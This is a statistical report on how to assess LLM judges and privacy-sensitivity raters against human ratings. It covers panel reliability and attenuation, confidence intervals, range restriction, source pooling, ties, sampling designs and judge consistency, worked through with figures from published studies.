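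### How disagreement lowers the correlation

We can treat each rating as having two parts: the collective view, which is the average rating the whole population would give the text, and the rater's departure from it. Single-rater reliability, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the collective view. Krippendorff's α gives a rough estimate of r. In Meisenbacher and colleagues' survey of 677 people, α was 0.39, so about 39% of the variation came from the collective view and the rest from individual differences.

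Averaging two people's ratings keeps the collective part and halves the variation from personal departures, which partly cancel out. The reliability of the mean is therefore 0.39/(0.39 + 0.305), or 0.56. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability, R, of the mean of any number of people, k:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The attenuation formula gives the effect on a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R of the panel mean × R of the model's scores)

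The true correlation is the one between the collective view and the model's scores without their random variation. That variation matters little if researchers average several runs. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the least consistent model had an α of 0.88 between runs, which gives the average of five runs a reliability of 0.97. If we ignore this variation, a model that tracked the collective view perfectly would have a correlation of √R with the panel mean, where R is the panel mean's reliability. For a panel of two people, that is √0.56, or 0.75.

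| People on the panel | Reliability of their mean (r = 0.39) | Perfect model's correlation (r = 0.39) | Perfect model's correlation (r = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 55 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last column uses the average α between pairs of participants in the same survey. α counts constant differences in strictness between participants as disagreement, but these differences don't affect the order of the mean ratings in a panel where everyone rates every text. The right value of r for such a panel may therefore be higher than 0.39.

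Both formulas are exact for Pearson's r and approximate for ranks. If ratings follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a ρ of 0.73, so the approximation is usually good enough. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides real ratings for checking the formulas. Three experts rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared three model judges with the experts' median rating and with a single expert. The α among the experts was 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance. The predictions below are calculated from those two values.

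| Quality rated | Model judge | ρ with the median of three | Predicted ρ with one expert | Actual ρ with one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | G-Eval | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | Mistral Large 2 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Relevance | G-Eval | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Relevance | Mistral Large 2 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Relevance | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

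The largest error is 0.04. With the judge's scores unchanged, its rank correlation falls by up to 0.12 when the panel shrinks from three people to one.

The formulas assume that people's departures from the collective view are independent. If everyone on the panel works in the same laboratory and shares its idea of privacy, averaging their ratings won't remove the departures they share. Their ratings will agree well, so the formulas will give a high reliability, but it will only show how reliably the panel measures that laboratory's view rather than the public's.

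### What this means for the privacy studies

Zhu and colleagues reported a ρ of about 0.91 between their scorer and two annotators. If those annotators had agreed only as much as the survey's participants, a perfect scorer should have reached only 0.75, or 0.84 with the higher value of r. Correcting 0.91 for a reliability of 0.56 gives a true correlation of 1.22, which is impossible, so one of the assumptions must be wrong.

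The two annotators may have agreed with each other much more than members of the public do. For a perfect scorer to have a correlation of 0.914 with the mean of two people, r would have to be about 0.72, and an imperfect scorer would need a higher r. That is plausible for two researchers who trained on the same legal definition and used a rubric with examples. It is also probably easier to agree on whether a phone number identifies someone than on how private a confession is.

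Alternatively, the scorer may have learned the two annotators' personal habits from the ratings used to train it. The attenuation formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the panel's. The correlation between the two annotators would help to show which explanation is right. If it was well above 0.7, their agreement alone could account for the result, but if it was about 0.4, the scorer must have learned something specific to these two people.

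The correction changes Wu and colleagues' results only modestly, even though only about five people rated each response. With an r of 0.36, the mean of five ratings has a reliability of 0.74, and a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.86. Dividing the reported correlations by 0.86 raises their range from 0.24–0.68 to about 0.28–0.79. Mistral's 0.07 on the privacy questions rises only to 0.08, so the small panel doesn't explain why the weaker models did badly.

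GPT-5's corrected correlation of 0.79 suggests that it rated privacy about as well as a panel of three participants, whose mean rating would also correlate at 0.79 with the collective view. This estimate is rough because it depends on r. If r were 0.25, the corrected correlation would be 0.86, and if r were 0.45, it would be 0.76. A paper that reports a corrected correlation should therefore also give the uncorrected one and the value of r.

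### Does the model agree with people better than they agree with each other?

Researchers often compare the model with the panel mean but compare each person only with other individuals. This gives the model an easier target, and they then conclude that it agrees with the panel as well as a person does.

For example, in the management study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, sixteen managers and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each gave 40 ratings, scoring ten AI-written business decisions on four qualities, such as how practical each decision was. The average ρ across the 120 pairs of managers was 0.158, while the judge's ρ with the managers' mean was 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge matches the group "more consistently than any single expert aligns with another". This isn't literally true, because the closest pair of managers had a ρ of 0.88. More importantly, the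 0.158 is weak evidence of how well one manager would match the group.

A fair comparison gives each person the same target as the model:

1. Remove one person from the panel and average everyone else's ratings.
2. Correlate the removed person's ratings with that average.
3. Correlate the model's scores with the same average, using the same texts.
4. Repeat this for every person, then compare the two sets of correlations.

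In a small panel, it is essential to exclude a person's own ratings from the panel mean before correlating their ratings with it. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.39, each person's ratings will correlate at 0.83 with the mean of both, because half of that mean is their own rating.

The full calculation needs the individual ratings, but the average correlation between pairs gives an estimate. If that average is r, one person's expected correlation with the mean of m others is:

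r × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

For one manager and the other 15, this gives 0.34. The judge's 0.715 is about twice as high, so the judge probably agreed with the group more closely than a typical manager did. But the reported comparison made it look more than four times as good.

The fair comparison changes the conclusion of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people's expectations of a chatbot affect how they rate it. The 162 participants used a chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three members of the researchers' lab checked its scores on 54 submissions per task. The paper reports an average ρ of 0.301 between GPT-5 and people and 0.298 between people. It describes these as the same statistic, but the first compares GPT-5 with the mean of three people's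 scores, while the second compares people in pairs.

The last two columns of this table are estimates calculated from the reported figures. They compare both the person and the judge with the mean of two people's ratings.

| Task | Two people (reported) | Judge and mean of three (reported) | One person and mean of two others | Judge and mean of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
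| Message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The judge seems slightly better than a person at scoring pictures, but only about half as good at scoring messages and acronyms. Averaging the three tasks hid this difference, and the unequal targets made the judge look better on all three.

A judge can correlate more strongly with the raters' average than two raters correlate with each other, so human agreement is not the practical ceiling that Morabito and colleagues call it. By the attenuation formula, a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of 0.81 on pictures, 0.73 on messages and 0.68 on acronyms. On pictures, the actual judge exceeded the agreement between raters. After correction, its correlations are 0.71 on pictures and 0.23 on both messages and acronyms. Disagreement among the raters therefore explains only a small part of the poor results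 on messages and acronyms, although Morabito and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the subjectivity of the tasks.

By the same estimate, one participant in the large privacy survey should have a correlation of about 0.62 with the mean of the other 54 people who rated a text, or 0.73 using the higher value of r. Mistral Large 3 had an α of 0.716 with the panel mean. Its correlation was probably at least that high, because α also falls when raters differ in strictness. This suggests that the model matched the average about as well as an ordinary participant did, and perhaps better.

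### How uncertain is ρ with few texts?

Even with a perfect panel, ρ depends on which texts the researchers happened to draw. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval based on the Fisher transformation. This converts ρ to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

For Spearman's ρ with n texts, a good approximation to the standard error of z is:

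SE = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

The interval runs from z − 1.96 × SE to z + 1.96 × SE, and reversing the transformation converts both ends back to correlations. For a ρ of 0.914 and 200 texts, z is 1.551 and the standard error is 0.085. The ends are 1.385 and 1.718, which correspond to correlations of 0.88 and 0.94.

| Texts | Interval for ρ = 0.70 | Interval for ρ = 0.914 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 to 0.88 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
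| 40 | 0.47 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.61 to 0.77 | 0.88 to 0.94 |

Zhu and colleagues don't report how many texts they tested the scorer on, and that number affects how uncertain the correlation is. If they used all 200 snippets from a dataset, the choice of texts adds only modest uncertainty. If they held back 40 for testing, the true correlation could be as low as 0.82.

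Intervals become very wide when researchers divide a small sample into groups. Ozturk Birim and colleagues report a separate ρ for each of four qualities, each based on ten decisions. The highest is 0.915, for the quality of the justification, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.98. The lowest is 0.530, for how practical the decision was, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.88. These results can't establish that the judge was better at rating one quality than the other.

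Morabito and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people more closely on work produced with Claude models (ρ = 0.483) than on work produced with GPT models (ρ = 0.179), and they advise readers to treat the Claude results as more reliable. But the reported p-values imply about 27 submissions in each group, which gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.74 for Claude and −0.22 to 0.53 for GPT. With samples this small, a difference of this size would often arise by chance.

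The judge's low correlations on messages and acronyms are also uncertain. With 54 submissions, the interval for messages runs from −0.10 to 0.42. The judge may have been unable to rank the messages, or it may have ranked them about as well as a person. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that the judge was as good as people on this task, but it doesn't prove that the judge was worse.

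The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. The management study's 40 ratings come from only ten decisions, and a well-written decision may score highly on all four qualities. The interval of 0.49 to 0.85 for the judge's overall ρ, calculated with n = 40, is therefore probably too narrow.

### Which people happened to take part?

The Fisher interval treats the panel as fixed, so it reflects how the correlation might vary with other texts but not with other annotators.

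Suppose half the population is like Ann, the invented annotator who looks for identifying details, and half is like Ben, who looks at the topic. A model gives every text the same rating Ann would. On the four texts from the earlier example, its ρ is 1.00 with a panel of two Anns, 0.95 with one of each, and 0.80 with two Bens. A researcher who recruits two people at random has a one-in-four chance of getting two Anns and the same chance of getting two Bens. If each panel rated 1,000 texts of each kind, the Fisher interval would be extremely narrow, but ρ would still depend on who was on the panel.

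The ranking of real judges can even reverse when a single expert replaces the panel as the reference. Elangovan and colleagues looked separately at the 19% of summaries on which experts agreed least about relevance. Mistral Large 2 had a higher ρ than Claude 3 Sonnet when measured against the experts' median (0.42 vs. 0.36), but a lower ρ when measured against one expert (0.19 vs. 0.22). The second gap is small, but a team with only that expert's ratings could have chosen Claude 3 Sonnet instead.

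A bootstrap can cover both sources of uncertainty. The researchers repeatedly create imitation studies from their own data:

1. Draw as many texts as the study contains, with replacement, so that some texts appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of people as the panel contains, also with replacement, keeping all of each person's ratings together.
3. Average the drawn people's ratings of the drawn texts and calculate ρ with the model.
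4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw should keep related ratings together. In the management study, this means drawing whole decisions with all four ratings, not 40 separate ratings. To compare two models, researchers should use the same draws for both and record the difference in ρ each time. Two separate intervals can overlap even when one model is consistently better, because both models may be less accurate on the same texts.

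The bootstrap can't supply information about people who weren't in the study. Its draws also repeat annotators. With a panel of two, half of the draws contain the same person twice, and with a panel of five, an average draw contains only about 3.4 different people. This makes the drawn panels noisier than the real one, so the interval tends to be too low.

This affects how a team should spend a fixed budget. Suppose it can afford 400 human ratings, r is 0.39, and the model's true correlation with the collective view is 0.80. The table shows what to expect from three designs.

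| Design | Expected ρ | 95% interval | Interval after correction for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 texts, 2 people each | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| 80 texts, 5 people each | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| 40 texts, 10 people each | 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

After correction, the first two designs are almost equally precise. But the correction assumes that r is known, and two people form only one pair for estimating it. Five people form ten pairs, and the team can also see whether one of them rates unusually. The five-person design is therefore usually better, unless the team needs many texts for another reason, such as finding rare but very private ones.

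### Separating the texts that people agree on

A single correlation combines texts on which people agree with texts on which they don't. Elangovan and colleagues proposed calculating results separately for each group. One of their tests used sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. Five people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Claude 3 Sonnet did the same.

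| Sentence pairs | Share of the dataset | α among people | α between the model and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model appears to agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other, but the separate results show that this advantage comes entirely from the pairs on which people disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern for summaries and people's preferences between chatbot answers.

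They also showed that a rater with no ability can benefit when people disagree. In a simulation, they gave each item two human labels and added a third at random. If the two people disagree, the random label matches one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other on that item. When enough items had conflicting human labels, the random rater appeared to match people better than they matched one another.

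The comparison for the unanimous pairs has its own bias. The α is 1.00 because the researchers selected pairs on which all five people agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with them. The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 therefore exaggerates how far the model falls short of a person. A fairer comparison would use some people to sort the texts and others to compare with the model.

The model's errors on these pairs are stronger evidence because disagreement within the panel can't explain them. The model chose a different label from all five people in 11% of the unanimous cases, and in 20% of those in a similar dataset called SNLI. Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model, so we can infer little about current models from these percentages, but the method applies to any model. A privacy team could use it to look for texts that everyone on the panel rated 5 and the model rated 2.

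For subjective tasks, Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that uses every rating from the panel instead of reducing them to one. It groups texts by their median human rating and, within each group, compares the distribution of human ratings with the distribution of the model's ratings. The comparison uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The final figure is the average over the groups, weighted by their size. Suppose that, for texts with a median of 3, a quarter of human ratings are 2, half are 3 and a quarter are 4. A model that always answers 3 matches the median every time, but its divergence is 0.31 because its ratings don't vary as the human ratings do.

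This measure can miss errors on individual texts because it pools all the texts in a group. A model could swap its ratings of two texts in the same group without changing the result. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside correlations for each level of agreement.

Later researchers don't always follow that advice. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite the paper to support their use of rank correlation and to explain why their managers disagreed, but they report results only for the whole set of decisions and for each quality, not by level of agreement. Elangovan and colleagues also have reservations about rank correlation, because five-point ratings produce many ties.

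The survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues would suit an analysis that groups texts by annotator agreement, because it has about 55 ratings per text, enough to see clearly where people disagree. With two annotators, some texts will look uncontroversial only because both people happened to choose the same number. Agreement may also depend on how extreme a text is. Elangovan and colleagues found that experts rating the coherence of summaries agreed more often on ratings of 1 and 5 than on those in between. Unanimous texts may therefore include a larger share of extreme cases, which are easier to rank, so a model's ρ could be higher on them even if the model is no better at judging difficult texts.

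## How does the choice of texts change the correlation?

A correlation depends on the texts as well as the model. Almost any rater can tell that a psychiatric history is more private than a restaurant review, but ranking ten psychiatric histories is much harder. The same model therefore gets a higher ρ on a varied sample than on a uniform one, without being any more accurate.

### Range restriction

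Suppose a model's score for a text is the text's true sensitivity plus a random error. Suppose also that, in a varied sample, true sensitivity has a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.235. True sensitivity then accounts for 1/1.235, or 81%, of the variance in the model's scores. The correlation between the model's scores and true sensitivity is the square root of 0.81, which is 0.90.

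Now suppose the researchers pick texts whose true scores are only half as spread out. Halving the spread cuts the variance to 0.25, while the errors stay as large as before. The share due to true scores falls to 0.25/0.485, or 52%, and the correlation falls to 0.72. Statisticians call this range restriction. If R is the correlation in the original sample and u is the new spread divided by the old one, the general formula is:

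new correlation = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

| Spread of true scores | Correlation if R = 0.90 | Correlation if R = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the original | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Same as the original | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Three quarters | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The formula assumes that errors are equally large across the scale, and it is only approximate for ranks.

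The panel mean also becomes less reliable, because people's disagreements don't shrink along with the differences between texts. With five people and a single-rater reliability of 0.39, this model's observed correlation would be 0.79 on the varied sample and 0.48 on the narrow one. Correcting for the panel's reliability on the narrow sample would raise 0.48 to 0.72, not to 0.90. Wu and colleagues' study of privacy-sensitive scenarios had both problems.

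*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in a different task, judging whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, "The Fast and the Furious" may mean the 2001 film in one database and the whole series in the other. The two researchers scored 102 pairs of entries on a 10-point scale and compared their average scores with those of three language models.

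Over all 102 pairs, ρ was between 0.86 and 0.92. It was between 0.78 and 0.87 among the 52 non-matching pairs, but only between 0.23 and 0.41 among the 50 matching pairs. The researchers had given every matching pair a high score, averaging 9.8, so there was little ranking among them for a model to reproduce.

Much of the overall ρ comes from the gap between the two groups. If a judge separated two equal groups perfectly but ordered the pairs within each group at random, its ρ would still be about 0.75.

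The correlations may also be low because the models based their scores on another system's verdict on each pair, which they could see. Ravideshik and Kejriwal consider the pattern consistent with that bias but not proof of it, because the lack of spread would lower ρ anyway and the groups are small. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a ρ of 0.23 runs from −0.06 to 0.48.

Researchers can check whether a narrow range explains a poor result by measuring how well people agree when they rank the same texts. Ozturk Birim and colleagues plausibly attribute their judge's weak correlation on how practical decisions were to near-ceiling scores from both the judge and the managers. But if each manager's ratings still correlated well with the average of the other managers' ratings, the range would have been wide enough, and the weak correlation would be due to the judge.

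### Pooling texts from different sources

You can often guess roughly how private a text is from its source. Meisenbacher and colleagues published average ratings for each of their ten datasets. This table compares the human averages with those of GPT-4o and the smallest Llama model.

| Source | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit confessions | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
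| Mental-health forum | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Reddit legal advice | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Medical questions | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Reddit mental-health posts | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Enron emails | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Blogs | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Tweets | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Trustpilot reviews | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Across these ten averages, ρ between people and GPT-4o is 0.97, a figure calculated for this report from the paper's published averages. Averaging 25 texts cancels out many errors, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o orders individual texts as well. Even the small Llama model, which rated nearly everything as private, has a ρ of 0.72 across the ten sources.

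A rater that gave every text its source's average rating would therefore do fairly well on the mixed sample. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of its correlation with the collective view. Individual ratings have a total variance of about 1.84. If the single-rater reliability is 0.39, real differences between texts account for about 0.72 of that variance. The variance between the source averages is 0.40, which is 56% of 0.72, so the correlation would be √0.56, or about 0.75. Using the higher reliability of 0.54 lowers the estimate to 0.64.

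Much of Mistral Large 3's agreement with the panel mean on these texts (α = 0.716) could therefore come from recognising the type of text.

Researchers in machine translation have built raters of this kind on purpose. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, which score a translation without access to all the relevant text. One uses only the original sentence. It scored 0.262 on one measure of agreement with human ratings, ranking thirteenth among the metrics tested, but 0.000 on two others. The likely reason is that some sentences are harder to translate than others, which helps the metric when a measure compares translations of different sentences. When a measure compares translations of the same sentence, the metric gives them all the same score. A privacy study could include a similar baseline by giving every text the average rating of its source.

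Using the type of text as a clue to privacy risk helps when a team is searching a mixed archive, because posts on a mental-health forum are, on average, more private than reviews. It doesn't help when the archive contains only forum posts, or when the team is comparing two anonymised versions of the same post.

Researchers should therefore report ρ within each source as well as the pooled figure. ρ is normally somewhat lower within a source, because texts from one source differ less from one another. By the estimate above, the spread within a source is about two thirds of the overall spread. If a model has an overall correlation of 0.90 and its errors are unrelated to the source, it should reach about 0.81 within a source. A much larger drop would suggest that the model relies on the type of text.

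With 25 texts per source, the correlation for each source is imprecise. A ρ of 0.60, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.82. Averaging the correlations from ten sources narrows the interval to between 0.50 and 0.68 if the model is about equally good on all of them. GPT-4o gave nearly all the tweets a 1, so they would contribute almost nothing to its average.

### Skewed samples and ties

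Most everyday writing isn't very private. Loiseau and colleagues had Mistral Large 3 rate 200,000 texts, and it rated 46% as harmless and 6% as extremely private. A random sample of 40 of these texts would contain two or three extremely private ones on average and have a 7% chance of containing none.

Loiseau and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the natural scarcity of highly private content online. Ordinary online writing could be much more skewed than their sample, because they took equal numbers of texts from ten sources, half of which deal with health, legal trouble or confessions. Only 1.7% of the tweets scored 3 or above, so a random sample of 100 tweets would have an 18% chance of containing none.

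A skewed distribution of privacy levels changes which rating errors affect ρ most. Imagine 100 texts in about the same proportions as the corpus, with 46, 17, 17, 14 and 6 texts at levels 1 to 5. The harmless texts at level 1 all get a rank of 23.5, while those at levels 2, 4 and 5 get ranks of 55, 87.5 and 97.5. The difference in rank between levels 1 and 2 is therefore about three times as large as between levels 4 and 5, although confusing the two most private levels may do more harm.

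A model could even rate all six extremely private texts as harmless and still have a ρ of 0.78 if it rated the other 94 correctly, though its Pearson correlation would be lower, at 0.70. Conde and colleagues recommend calculating both coefficients, because a Spearman correlation above the Pearson one suggests that the raters agree in the middle of the scale but not on some extreme items. Comparing the two takes almost no extra work, but it can't replace counting the private texts the model missed.

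Ties also limit how high ρ can go. If a model gives every text a different score and never contradicts the panel's order, its ρ is:

maximum ρ = √(1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n))

Here n is the number of texts and t is the number that share each panel rating. With 18 harmless texts and two private ones, a model that gives every text a different rating can reach a correlation of at most 0.52. A model that uses just two ratings could reach 1.00 by finding both private texts, but because there are so few, missing one would lower its correlation to 0.69.

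In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with POLLUX, a benchmark for Russian-language writing by AI models. Experts scored each answer on a long list of criteria, mostly as 0, 1 or 2. The researchers warn that ties in small subsamples lower ρ, make it unstable and cap its maximum, so they pool the ratings by model and by type of task before calculating it.

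Pooling ratings across criteria gives a larger sample, but typical scores differ greatly between criteria. The experts' average was 1.99 for avoiding excessive repetition and 0.09 for showing initiative. A judge that always gave each criterion its usual score would therefore put many of the pooled ratings in the right order. It is safer to collect more ratings for each criterion, or to report error counts where nearly all the scores are the same.

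Averaging several people's ratings breaks many ties, but the resulting order may be mostly noise. If five people give two harmless texts averages of 1.2 and 1.4, a single point from one person may account for the difference. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) raises a similar concern about word ratings for smell and touch, where most scores are low because very few words relate to either sense. It calculates the correlations with both the original values and values rounded to whole numbers. If rounding greatly changed a privacy rater's ρ, the result would depend on tiny differences between similar texts.

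### Three ways to choose the texts

Researchers can sample texts at random, spread the sample evenly across levels of estimated risk, or oversample risky texts. How this choice affects the correlation depends on the errors a model makes. In the table, one model makes random errors of the same size on all texts, while the other rates every extremely private text as harmless and makes no other mistakes. The figures for the first model are estimates from the range restriction formula.

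| Sample of 100 texts | Correlation with random errors | ρ when the model misses all extremely private texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with 46, 17, 17, 14 and 6 texts at levels 1 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Balanced, with 20 texts at each level | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 50 harmless and 50 extremely private texts | 0.83 | Undefined |

On the random sample, the model that misses the most private texts looks better than the model with random errors. Its failure is visible on the balanced sample and on the extremes-only sample, where it rates every text 1. However, the extremes-only sample also makes the model with random errors look better than it is.

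A random sample of the texts people will use the model on gives the most direct estimate of its performance on those texts, but few of them will be risky. A team that mainly wants to find risky texts may need to sample thousands before it can precisely measure the model's performance on the risky ones.

To cover a range of estimated risk, Meisenbacher and colleagues sorted texts by how confidently a model could guess the author, then took texts at even intervals along the list. This guarantees some texts from both ends but keeps the original proportions, so if most texts have low confidence scores, most of the sample will too. Taking equal numbers from each band of scores would include more of the rare, high-risk texts. Both methods depend on how good the risk estimate is, and how easily a model recognises an author is a poor guide to how sensitive a topic is.

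Adding extra risky texts to a sample gives more information about such texts, but the pooled correlation then describes an artificial mix. For example, in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated recordings of a customer-support voice agent. The sample contained 152 ordinary conversations and 57 clips that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by adding noise or silence.

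| Ratings of audio clarity | ρ between two people | ρ between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| All 209 recordings | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 152 ordinary conversations | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The correlations came almost entirely from the damaged clips. People rated the ordinary conversations 4.59 out of 5 for clarity on average and barely agreed on how to rank them, so the model had little agreement to match. Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the pooled correlation measured the sensitivity to damage that people and the model shared.

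The damaged clips were still useful as a separate test. Clipping the loudest parts of the sound in eight recordings lowered people's average clarity rating by at least a point on all eight, while the model's rating fell on none. A privacy study could likewise add names or diagnoses to harmless texts and report how often the model's risk rating rises, without including those texts in its main ρ.

A team can also use the model's own scores to choose which texts people rate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people rate 300 of 2,500 AI responses, chosen partly to cover low, middle and high scores from model judges. For one trait, the correlation between judges and people was 0.78 using the judges' scores for those 300 responses and 0.63 using their scores for all 2,500. Contreras warns that the wider range of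 scores in the subset contributed to the higher correlation. Also, people and judges rated the same responses only for the 0.78 figure.

To make claims about the full collection from such a sample, researchers have to weight each text by how many it represents. Suppose a model rates 100,000 texts in the proportions of Loiseau's corpus, and people check 40 texts from each of its five ratings. Each checked text that the model rated harmless represents about 1,150 texts, while each one rated extremely private represents about 160. If people find one extremely private text among the 40 rated harmless, the best estimate is that the model rated about 1,150 such texts harmless in the whole collection, which the unweighted ρ would not show. Even if they find none, the true number could be as high as 3,300 at the 95% confidence level.

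### Does the result carry over to other texts?

Zhu and colleagues found a ρ of about 0.91 on both medical conversations and company emails. The similar results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the scorer would do on legal questions or anonymous confessions, which may identify someone through a combination of events even when they contain no names or phone numbers.

A study outside privacy shows that at least moderate correlations in two domains don't guarantee one in a third. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o marked AI models' answers to questions from Japan's national school tests. The correlation between the models' GPT-4o-marked and human-marked accuracy was 0.899 in science, 0.600 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. GPT-4o's marking may not fully explain the drop, because there were only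 four open-ended Japanese questions and the models did badly on all of them, with human-marked accuracy near 25%.

Correlations can vary widely even within a single field. The healthcare studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* have a median correlation of 0.69, but some results are far higher or lower. The studies use different models, tasks and measures, so the texts alone don't explain the variation. Still, a team working with a new kind of medical text can't assume its correlation will be close to the median.

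Researchers who train their own rater can test transfer directly by training on nine of the ten sources, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this for every source. Loiseau and colleagues didn't run such a test, but they name unfamiliar kinds of text as an open problem. Leaving out all the mental-health sources together would be a harder test, because much of what a model learns from one such forum applies to the others.

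Public datasets raise a further doubt, because a language model may have been trained on the test texts. The Enron emails have been public since 2003, and Meisenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for this possibility. This is less of a problem than it would be in a quiz, because the texts don't come with correct privacy ratings. But a model might recognise an Enron email and treat its contents as public knowledge, or use facts about the sender that the email doesn't contain. Newer models may also have been trained on the survey's human ratings, which the researchers released in 2025, and this could directly inflate agreement.

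New texts avoid both problems. Martynov and colleagues had experts write all 2,100 tasks in their benchmark from scratch and forbade them to copy from the internet or books. This took about two hours per task, even for the shorter ones. Invented texts would also keep real people's secrets from annotators, but they may be more stereotyped than real confessions, and so easier to rate. It takes less work to collect a few dozen recent texts of the same kind and check whether ρ is clearly lower on them than on the public ones.

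Language and culture also limit the claim. The texts in Loiseau's corpus and those rated in the survey it builds on are all in English, and the survey accepted only people who said they were fluent in English. Only 35 participants came from Asia and 26 from South America, which gives about three and two ratings per text, respectively. Those groups are too small to show reliably whether a model follows the views of people in either region.

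## What else can make a model rater look better than it is?

Even with a large panel and well-chosen texts, the way researchers build the rater, collect the human ratings or report the result can make a model look better than it is. Much of the evidence comes from fields other than privacy, where researchers have tested model judges on a larger scale.

### Consistency mistaken for correctness

*Reliability without Validity* shows how far a judge's consistency and its validity can diverge. It tested 21 models from nine providers as judges, which picked the better answer from pairs of AI answers on each of three benchmarks. The researchers showed pairs in both orders and, for most models, repeated the judgments three to five times.

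Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with an α of 0.992 between runs on the MT-Bench benchmark. But the share of its verdicts favoring the first answer was 19 percentage points from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs, and its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern.

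The paper's claim that the most reproducible judges are among the least valid overstates the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the third-highest consistency, little position bias and the highest kappa on MT-Bench. High consistency is therefore very weak evidence about whether a judge's verdicts are right.

A privacy rater usually scores one text at a time, so the order of answers can't bias its scores, but other irrelevant details may. Researchers can test for this by listing the scale from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, or by replacing one invented name with another, and measuring how much the scores change. Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal this sensitivity.

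Agreement between different models has the same weakness. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) presents average agreement of 89.4% and 92.3% among three judges as evidence that its evaluation is reliable, but two of the three were Llama 4 models. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges agreed less with people than with one another, by 0.087 on one dataset and by 0.110 to 0.149 on another. Better models may not solve this, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

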